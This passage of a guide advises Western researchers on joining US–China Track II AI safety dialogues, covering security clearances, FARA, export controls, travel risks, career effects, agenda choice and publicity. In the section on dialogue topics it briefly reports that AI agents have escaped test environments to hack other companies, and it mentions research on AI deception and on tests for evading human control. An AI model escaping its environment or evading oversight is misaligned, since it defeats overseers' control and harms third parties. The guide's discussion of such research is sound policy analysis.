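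The same guide gives the Boren Awards as a counterexample. This US government programme for people who hope to work in federal agencies includes China among its preferred countries for study. Walsh and colleagues also state that there is "no country blacklist".

Toner's warning is compatible with both points, since agencies can want staff who know China and still refuse an individual whose contacts look risky. The Boren programme also offers little reassurance to dialogue participants, because the government chose and funded those students, whereas a Track II trip may have had no government approval. Toner's point about close contacts fits the guidelines well, as a long stay probably matters mainly because of the relationships it leads to.

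### People who already hold a clearance

*Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (Security Executive Agent, 2017) requires clearance holders to submit an itinerary before unofficial foreign travel and, in most cases, to get approval from their agency, which can refuse. They must list planned meetings with foreign governments, companies or citizens, and report any change to the itinerary within five business days of returning. The rules also cover cleared consultants, contractors and grantees, so a professor with a part-time advisory role may need permission for a dialogue that an uncleared colleague can attend without it.

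Some foreign contacts must be reported as well. Limited or casual public contact is exempt, but a continuing association that involves affection or personal obligation must be reported, as must any contact in which the two people exchange personal information. That could include two researchers talking about their children over dinner, so it is safer to ask a security officer than to guess. Agencies can set stricter rules. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires departments to brief travellers on counterintelligence before they go.

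The US government now checks clearance holders continuously. At the end of June 2026 its main investigating agency, DCSA, stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. DCSA (2026) announced in May that cleared contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. A contact left out of a travel report could therefore come up later as an inconsistency, and failure to report can itself lead to the loss of a clearance.

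### Which laws apply

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (**FARA**) covers political and certain other work in the United States, but only when someone does it at the request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal, which can include a Chinese university. A researcher who gives a personal opinion at a dialogue does not meet that test, but one who agrees to present a Chinese institute's proposal to congressional offices might.

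The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) exempts people who engage only in genuine academic or scientific work. Under Justice Department regulations, they lose the exemption if they also engage in political activities for the foreign principal, which is why Senator Cruz could question whether a policy organisation could use it. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Civil enforcement continues, and a later attorney general could reverse the instruction.

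**Export controls** can apply to conversations. Sharing controlled technology with a Chinese national can count as an export even if both people are in Washington. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover published information, so participants can discuss a published paper freely. The regulations also do not cover the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to restrict. Participants need to check unpublished details of how an AI company trains its models before sharing them, and describing them in a closed meeting does not count as publishing them.

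The **Entity List** adds restrictions on particular organisations. The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI in January 2025 and BAAI, a Beijing laboratory, in March 2025. People from both had signed IDAIS statements. Americans may still talk to their staff and discuss published work, but they generally need a licence to give a listed organisation any software or technology that the export regulations cover. Sending BAAI an unpublished testing tool could therefore break the law even if sending it to an unlisted university would not. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended that extension for a year from November. Anyone dealing with a subsidiary should check whether the extension is back in force.

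Researchers with US federal funding must disclose foreign appointments, including unpaid and honorary ones, and outside support for their research. Those funded by the National Institutes of Health must generally also tell their institution about work-related travel paid for by a foreign university. A 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. It protects open scientific exchanges and international conferences unless an institution on a Defense Department list funds or organises them, so researchers should check the funders and organisers against that list.

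Critics of private diplomacy often cite the **Logan Act** of 1799. It forbids US citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat US government measures. Prosecutors have brought charges only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted nobody. Comparing ways to test AI models is very different from what the law describes, but advising Chinese officials on how to get chip controls lifted would be closer to it.

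### Travelling to China

In November 2024 the US State Department lowered its travel advisory for mainland China from level 3 to level 2 on its four-level scale. Level 2 means "exercise increased caution". The department kept a warning about arbitrary enforcement of local laws, including exit bans. Advisories can change quickly, so travellers should check again just before they leave.

China can impose an exit ban to stop a visitor from leaving, and the visitor may find out only at the airport. In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China had prevented an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving after a private visit. Most foreign visitors leave without trouble, and no exit ban on a Western participant in an AI safety dialogue is publicly known. But a ban can last for months, and an embassy has little power to end it.

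China's counter-espionage law is a more direct concern for researchers. Since July 2023 it has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to worry anyone who collects unpublished information. Giving a talk on model testing carries little obvious risk, but interviewing engineers about military AI or asking for internal policy documents carries more. This makes the subject matter of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue more delicate than that of a purely technical meeting.

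Rules in force since July 2024 let Chinese state security officers inspect electronic devices. Travellers should take a laptop and phone that hold only what they need for the trip, and assume that someone may read anything on them. Carrying controlled technology across the border on a laptop can also be an export under US law.

### Other nationalities, and people with family in China

The US clearance system does not cover British, Canadian and EU researchers unless they are also American citizens, but their own governments vet people for sensitive posts. US export rules can still apply to them if they pass on American technology.

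Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025, requires people to register if a foreign power directs them to try to influence British politics. At the launch, ministers placed Russia and Iran, but not China, in the scheme's stricter tier. Chinese students also need security vetting for postgraduate study in AI in Britain, according to 80,000 Hours, which can complicate exchanges that grow out of a dialogue.

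Canada's federal research funders refuse grants for sensitive technology, including some AI research, if a researcher on the project has ties to a listed foreign institution or receives money or in-kind support from one. A Canadian should check the list before letting a Chinese university pay for anything. Canadians also have a particular reason to take detention seriously. Working for a think tank, the International Crisis Group, did not protect the former diplomat Michael Kovrig from a dispute between governments. China held him from December 2018 to September 2021, after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States.

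EU member states run their own clearance systems. China can also impose restrictions on European researchers. In March 2021 it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a leading German think tank, in response to EU sanctions on Chinese officials.

People with close relatives in China face greater risks under both countries' systems. US adjudicators are not allowed to discriminate by national origin, but they do consider where relatives live and whether a government could put pressure on them. At a House hearing in June 2026, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency named academic collaboration as one way China obtains American secrets. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told the same hearing to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

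Chinese authorities can question a researcher's relatives in China or stop them from leaving. China does not recognise dual nationality, so it may treat a visitor it considers Chinese as a citizen and refuse them access to a foreign consul. A researcher in that position should get individual legal advice before travelling, and may prefer a dialogue in a third country.

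## Deciding whether to take part, and how to do it

Whether to take part depends first on what job the researcher wants next, because a week of AI safety talks in Beijing could help one researcher's career but complicate another's security clearance. It also depends on how much one more participant is likely to achieve.

Part of the case for joining is that few people do this work. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, and that less than a tenth of them, or fewer than 100, work on coordination between China and the West. The estimate is rough and based on a count from October 2021, when three of the 60 staff and affiliates at GovAI and the Partnership on AI worked on China. The number has probably risen since.

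In the same guide, 80,000 Hours expects the median person in the field to have little impact, because several things must all go right. The person must be well placed when an important decision comes up, and must judge it well. AI must turn out to matter as much as people fear, and cooperation must be possible but not something governments would achieve anyway. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path to people it suits, because the impact could be very large if all of that happens and because China expertise is useful in other jobs. It calls its review a "shallow investigation".

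Those estimates concern full-time careers. Someone who goes to one meeting gives up less time but has even less chance of influencing anything. A single trip is still enough to attract a hostile article or add an entry to a clearance form. An occasional participant should have a definite reason to go, such as expertise needed for the agenda.

### Someone who wants a cleared government post

The US-China Education Trust, a non-profit, consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals for *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026). It found that agencies that rely on staff with experience in China are struggling to recruit them, because applicants fear being refused security clearance or waiting a long time for it.

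It is unclear whether that fear is justified. USCET's director, Rosie Levine, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances. Mondaq's *Know Before You Go*, written by lawyers, is much more cautious and lists China among the destinations that are "all bad ideas" for applicants. ClearanceJobs' *How to Keep Your Security Clearance While Traveling Overseas* (2025) attributes some of the worry to people confusing a "reportable event" with a "reportable offense". No published figures appear to compare applicants who have spent time in China with those who have not, so the harm is unproven but may still exist.

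The order of career steps matters most for this person. Many prominent participants worked in government first. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall was the first head of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts how they went to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss AI in April 2026, after leaving those jobs. Hass and Edelman of the Brookings dialogue are also former officials. But organisers look for former officials, so this pattern does not prove that joining a dialogue first and entering government later fails.

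Matthew Pottinger worked in China before he joined the US government. He reported from Beijing for Reuters and The Wall Street Journal from 1998 to 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he lived there when US–China relations were better, and 80,000 Hours expects former foreign correspondents to have an easier time than people who worked for bodies affiliated with the Chinese government.

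A ClearanceJobs writer advises people applying for a security clearance to reduce their foreign ties in the months and years before they apply, and never to hide them. Someone who expects to apply within a year or two should therefore probably postpone joining a dialogue, particularly one that leads to regular correspondence. Someone with only a vague idea of working in government has less reason to wait, and by waiting may miss a useful opportunity for the sake of a clearance they never seek.

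### Someone building a think-tank or university career

Policy scholars who join a dialogue can learn firsthand how Chinese experts argue and meet people they can ask about unclear Chinese documents. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at think tanks like Carnegie and Brookings to require a security clearance.

The main risk is what colleagues may think. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) surveyed 495 people who worked for or were affiliated with American think tanks and similar organisations. About 22 percent said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more hawkish ones, and 71 percent said they had not. In 55 further interviews, the pressure seemed to weigh more on people early or midway through their careers, women and minorities, and those who hoped to serve in government. Only 6 percent of the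 people invited completed the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. The questions were also about expressing opinions and did not cover attending meetings.

Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes an experiment with 1,249 US policymakers and foreign-policy experts. Unconditional support for a proposed scientific collaboration was 28 percent when the partner was China and 68 percent when it was Germany. None of the projects was about AI safety, and someone who opposes a proposal would not necessarily refuse to hire its author. Still, a junior scholar should expect some future employers to see China-related work as a drawback.

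Publishing on AI or China before joining a dialogue probably helps, because colleagues can then judge a researcher's work as well as the trip. Early-career scholars can also start in a group meant for them, such as the one the National Committee on American Foreign Policy runs with a young leaders' group at Tsinghua CISS (NCAFP, *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group*, 2026). Academics at public universities should check state law first, because USCET reports that some states have severely restricted dealings with China.

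### Someone who means to specialise in China–West work

Specialists gain the most from taking part, because relationships are a large part of their job and take years to build. If they refused every invitation, they would have little to specialise in. The downside is that hostility towards the field affects their whole careers, and either government can cut off their access.

According to 80,000 Hours, strong Mandarin is nearly essential for roles based in China and can also help a specialist move to other China work if the AI dialogues end. 80,000 Hours also warns that a job at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) or BAAI, both on the Entity List, could make it harder to get a US clearance or work with American partners later.

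A specialist who wants to keep the option of working in government should make that decision before taking a post or grant from a Chinese institution. The order of steps matters much less for someone who has ruled out government work.

### Check who is organising, paying and attending

Most of the advice on how to take part comes from people who run or join dialogues, and from Guest and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. This advice is experienced judgement at best, and no study appears to have measured whether following it protects anyone's career. Guest and colleagues say they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. They drew on past scientific meetings such as Pugwash, and on handbooks for unofficial diplomacy that mostly concern violent conflicts.

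A participant should first ask who is paying for the meeting and who is paying for their flight. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered too friendly to communism. Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations with no strong link to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on China.

Researchers who turn down Chinese hospitality must find someone else to pay or stay at home. Many people prefer to stay at home. *Clouded Vision*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that its author invited five young scholars and scientists to join a delegation whose hosts would cover their expenses. Three declined after showing interest, and two never replied. Difficult air travel may have put some of them off.

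Meeting in a neutral country makes it harder to portray Western researchers as Beijing's guests. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a round held in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks. The drawback is less access to senior Chinese officials, since both IDAIS meetings where participants reportedly saw them took place in China.

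Inviting participants from other countries helps the event's image, but agreement becomes harder as more of them join. They can also tilt the balance of participants toward the United States. In figures the guide cites, the ten countries that produced the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear American allies.

A delegation with both hawks and doves is easier to defend against the charge of being soft on China, though its members may agree on less. Guest and colleagues note that the mix improves the event's image less if the organisers keep the participants' names secret.

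### Ask the employer before accepting

Universities, think tanks and AI companies may have rules on foreign travel, hospitality and confidential information. Asking their employer first gives researchers a record of approval and someone who can confirm it if a journalist calls. Those with a security clearance must also contact their security officer, and ClearanceJobs recommends doing so as early as possible because approval can take time.

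USCET's *Academic Travel* also suggests consulting the host institution and people who have recently made a similar trip. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who hopes to change jobs to speak to people inside the organisations they might join. But a cautious employer may say no, and going anyway would then be much worse than never having asked.

80,000 Hours warns more broadly against unilateral action, even when people think it justified, and advises them to consult others, because in a field this small one person's mistake can harm everyone else's work. An example would be a participant privately offering Chinese officials a bargain that the rest of the delegation had never discussed. However, consultation is slower than acting alone and can give the most timid colleague a veto.

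### Agree what to discuss and what to leave out

In *Topics for track IIs*, an IAPS brief, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that are useful to discuss and carry little risk of two kinds of leak. The first is capabilities diffusion, which they call proliferation, in which a participant explains something that helps the other side build more powerful AI. The second is accidental disclosure of how capable a country's or company's systems already are. A researcher can cause the second without the first. For example, someone who mentions that their lab has just started testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons reveals no method, but a listener may conclude that the lab has a model capable enough to raise that concern.

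They recommend subjects that people can discuss using public information:

- how developers assess risks before releasing a model, and how outside auditors check them
- what each country has learned from regulating AI, including whether one regulator works better than several
- which red lines developers should not cross, and how anyone would know if they did
- published research on how AI systems deceive people or pursue goals their makers did not intend

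They also consider some technical safety work fairly low-risk, such as finding ways to detect abnormal behaviour in an AI system or to prevent accidents when several systems interact.

Participants should not share unpublished details of a model's design and training data, results from unreleased systems, or how a company protects its model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). They should also be careful about sharing safety techniques that make models more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both easier to control and a better product.

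A suitable question would be how much access an outside auditor should have to a model before its developer releases it. Both sides can answer from published work, and a good answer would help both. It would be unsuitable to ask how a lab fine-tuned its unreleased model to see whether it could design a pathogen, and how well the model did. An answer would reveal both a method of producing a dangerous ability and how far the lab has got.

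In their brief, Guest and Williams thought it safer to share technical details of tests for evading human control than of tests for offensive abilities, because a rival could hardly use a disobedient AI as a weapon. They admitted that tests for evasion might help people build better AI agents. Their reasoning has weakened since then. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions that agents have escaped their test environments to hack other companies, so the skills needed for evasion and attack now look much closer. Participants should probably stick to published methods for both kinds of test.

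In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, offers a looser rule, which compares how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can calculate those percentages during a meeting, but the comparison is the right one to make. If the details seem too risky to discuss, he suggests talking about broader approaches to testing.

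These precautions can go too far. Guest and colleagues think dialogues add little to diffusion, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. The IAPS brief covers only what is on the agenda, so following it doesn't protect against a participant who is there to spy.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) can help researchers choose an agenda. It compares 44 government and company documents from the two countries and finds strong overlap on making AI reliable and on telling users how it works, moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities and model testing, and weak overlap on privacy and legal liability. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

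A topic with moderate overlap may make for a better session. One Chinese state-linked think tank tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", near gambling and pornography, whereas American documents addressed how much AI would help someone build a weapon. Experts could usefully spend a morning discussing that difference. However, the comparison uses documents collected in April 2024 and relies heavily on an order by President Biden that the US government has since rescinded.

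Some subjects are better avoided. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the official talks should exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Sheehan says Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for chips. A private researcher has even more reason to avoid that bargain, because the law restricts unauthorised diplomacy. But export controls may be what the Chinese side most wants to discuss, and some participants will find an agenda without them one-sided.

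### Keep a record of contacts

A useful record lists the people the researcher met, their employers, any later messages, and any odd request, such as an offer of paid advice on unpublished work. USCET says that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. ClearanceJobs says that clearance cases involving foreign contacts often depend on the strength of the ties and the applicant's honesty. Few people can remember everyone they met seven years earlier, so a record helps an applicant answer accurately.

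Notes can also endanger the people quoted in them, because Chinese officers could inspect a laptop and find a record of who criticised the government. It is safer to record names, dates and subjects, leave out who said what, and write up anything sensitive after leaving China.

### Decide what to publish

Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House rule's ban on naming speakers, so that people can speak freely. Cerny and Truex's survey gives some support to the worry that people are less candid when others can identify them. They asked a random half of respondents to enter their names, which only the researchers could see. This made no overall difference, but among respondents who reported social pressure, those asked for their names expressed more hawkish views. That group was small, and answering a survey differs from taking part in a dialogue.

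Holding a dialogue in secret can also make it look as if the participants have something to hide. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, invited journalists and later said that this stopped it from looking like "a secretive meeting". A readout (the public summary issued afterwards) shows what the participants did, which makes wild accusations harder to sustain. But critics can also attack what it says and, often, search for the people it names.

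The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published its list of delegates in 2025. Others have chosen different forms:

- *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the announcement of the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, named its most famous participants, including Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton.
- Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, signed a summary of their Track II meeting themselves and reported the participants' views collectively.
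- Kelly and his two colleagues named themselves, described what each had argued and listed the forums where they spoke, but did not identify the people they met privately.

For a junior researcher, the collective summary is probably the safest of these, though it attracts less attention than a statement signed by famous scientists.

Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which organisers name only the participants who benefit from publicity and state openly that the list is incomplete. A Turing Award winner lends the meeting credibility and has little to lose, whereas a doctoral student might gain nothing from being named. But an incomplete list gives reporters a reason to look for the missing names, and anyone they find may seem to have been hiding. Participants should settle before they travel whether their names will appear and whether they can see the text before it is published.

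Participants whose names are left off a public list still have to declare the meeting on any required government forms. Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could or should hide participants from governments anyway. Confidentiality can prevent public embarrassment, which matters because officials avoid people who attract it. The Johnson administration kept away from Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

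### Prepare an answer to critics

It is easier to write a reply to critics before the trip than when a reporter calls. Guest and colleagues would start by arguing that an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, so even rivals gain when the other side understands the danger. Kelly and colleagues say that common cause on such risks "is not a concession", an argument a hawk might accept. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman said that his dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not mutual trust, which also answers the complaint that participants believe whatever they hear.

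Sheehan argues more specifically that Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but that a long conversation often shows whether the officials have thought about it. That is useful to know even if the talks produce no agreement. The argument is less convincing from a participant who cannot name anything they learned.

Kimmel advises AI safety advocates to refine their message for policymakers who have sat through years of failed talks. A modest account of a dialogue is easier to defend: "An American foundation paid for my trip and my university approved it. We spent two days on how to test AI models before release, and I discussed only published work." Promising a treaty will not impress these policymakers, and neither will claiming credit for the 2024 nuclear statement, because there is little evidence for that claim.

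Every part of that answer must be true, so a participant who accepted a free flight or signed a political statement needs a different answer. Some critics think any contact helps Beijing and will reject all of these replies, but the dean or security officer who reads the article the next morning is a more important audience.
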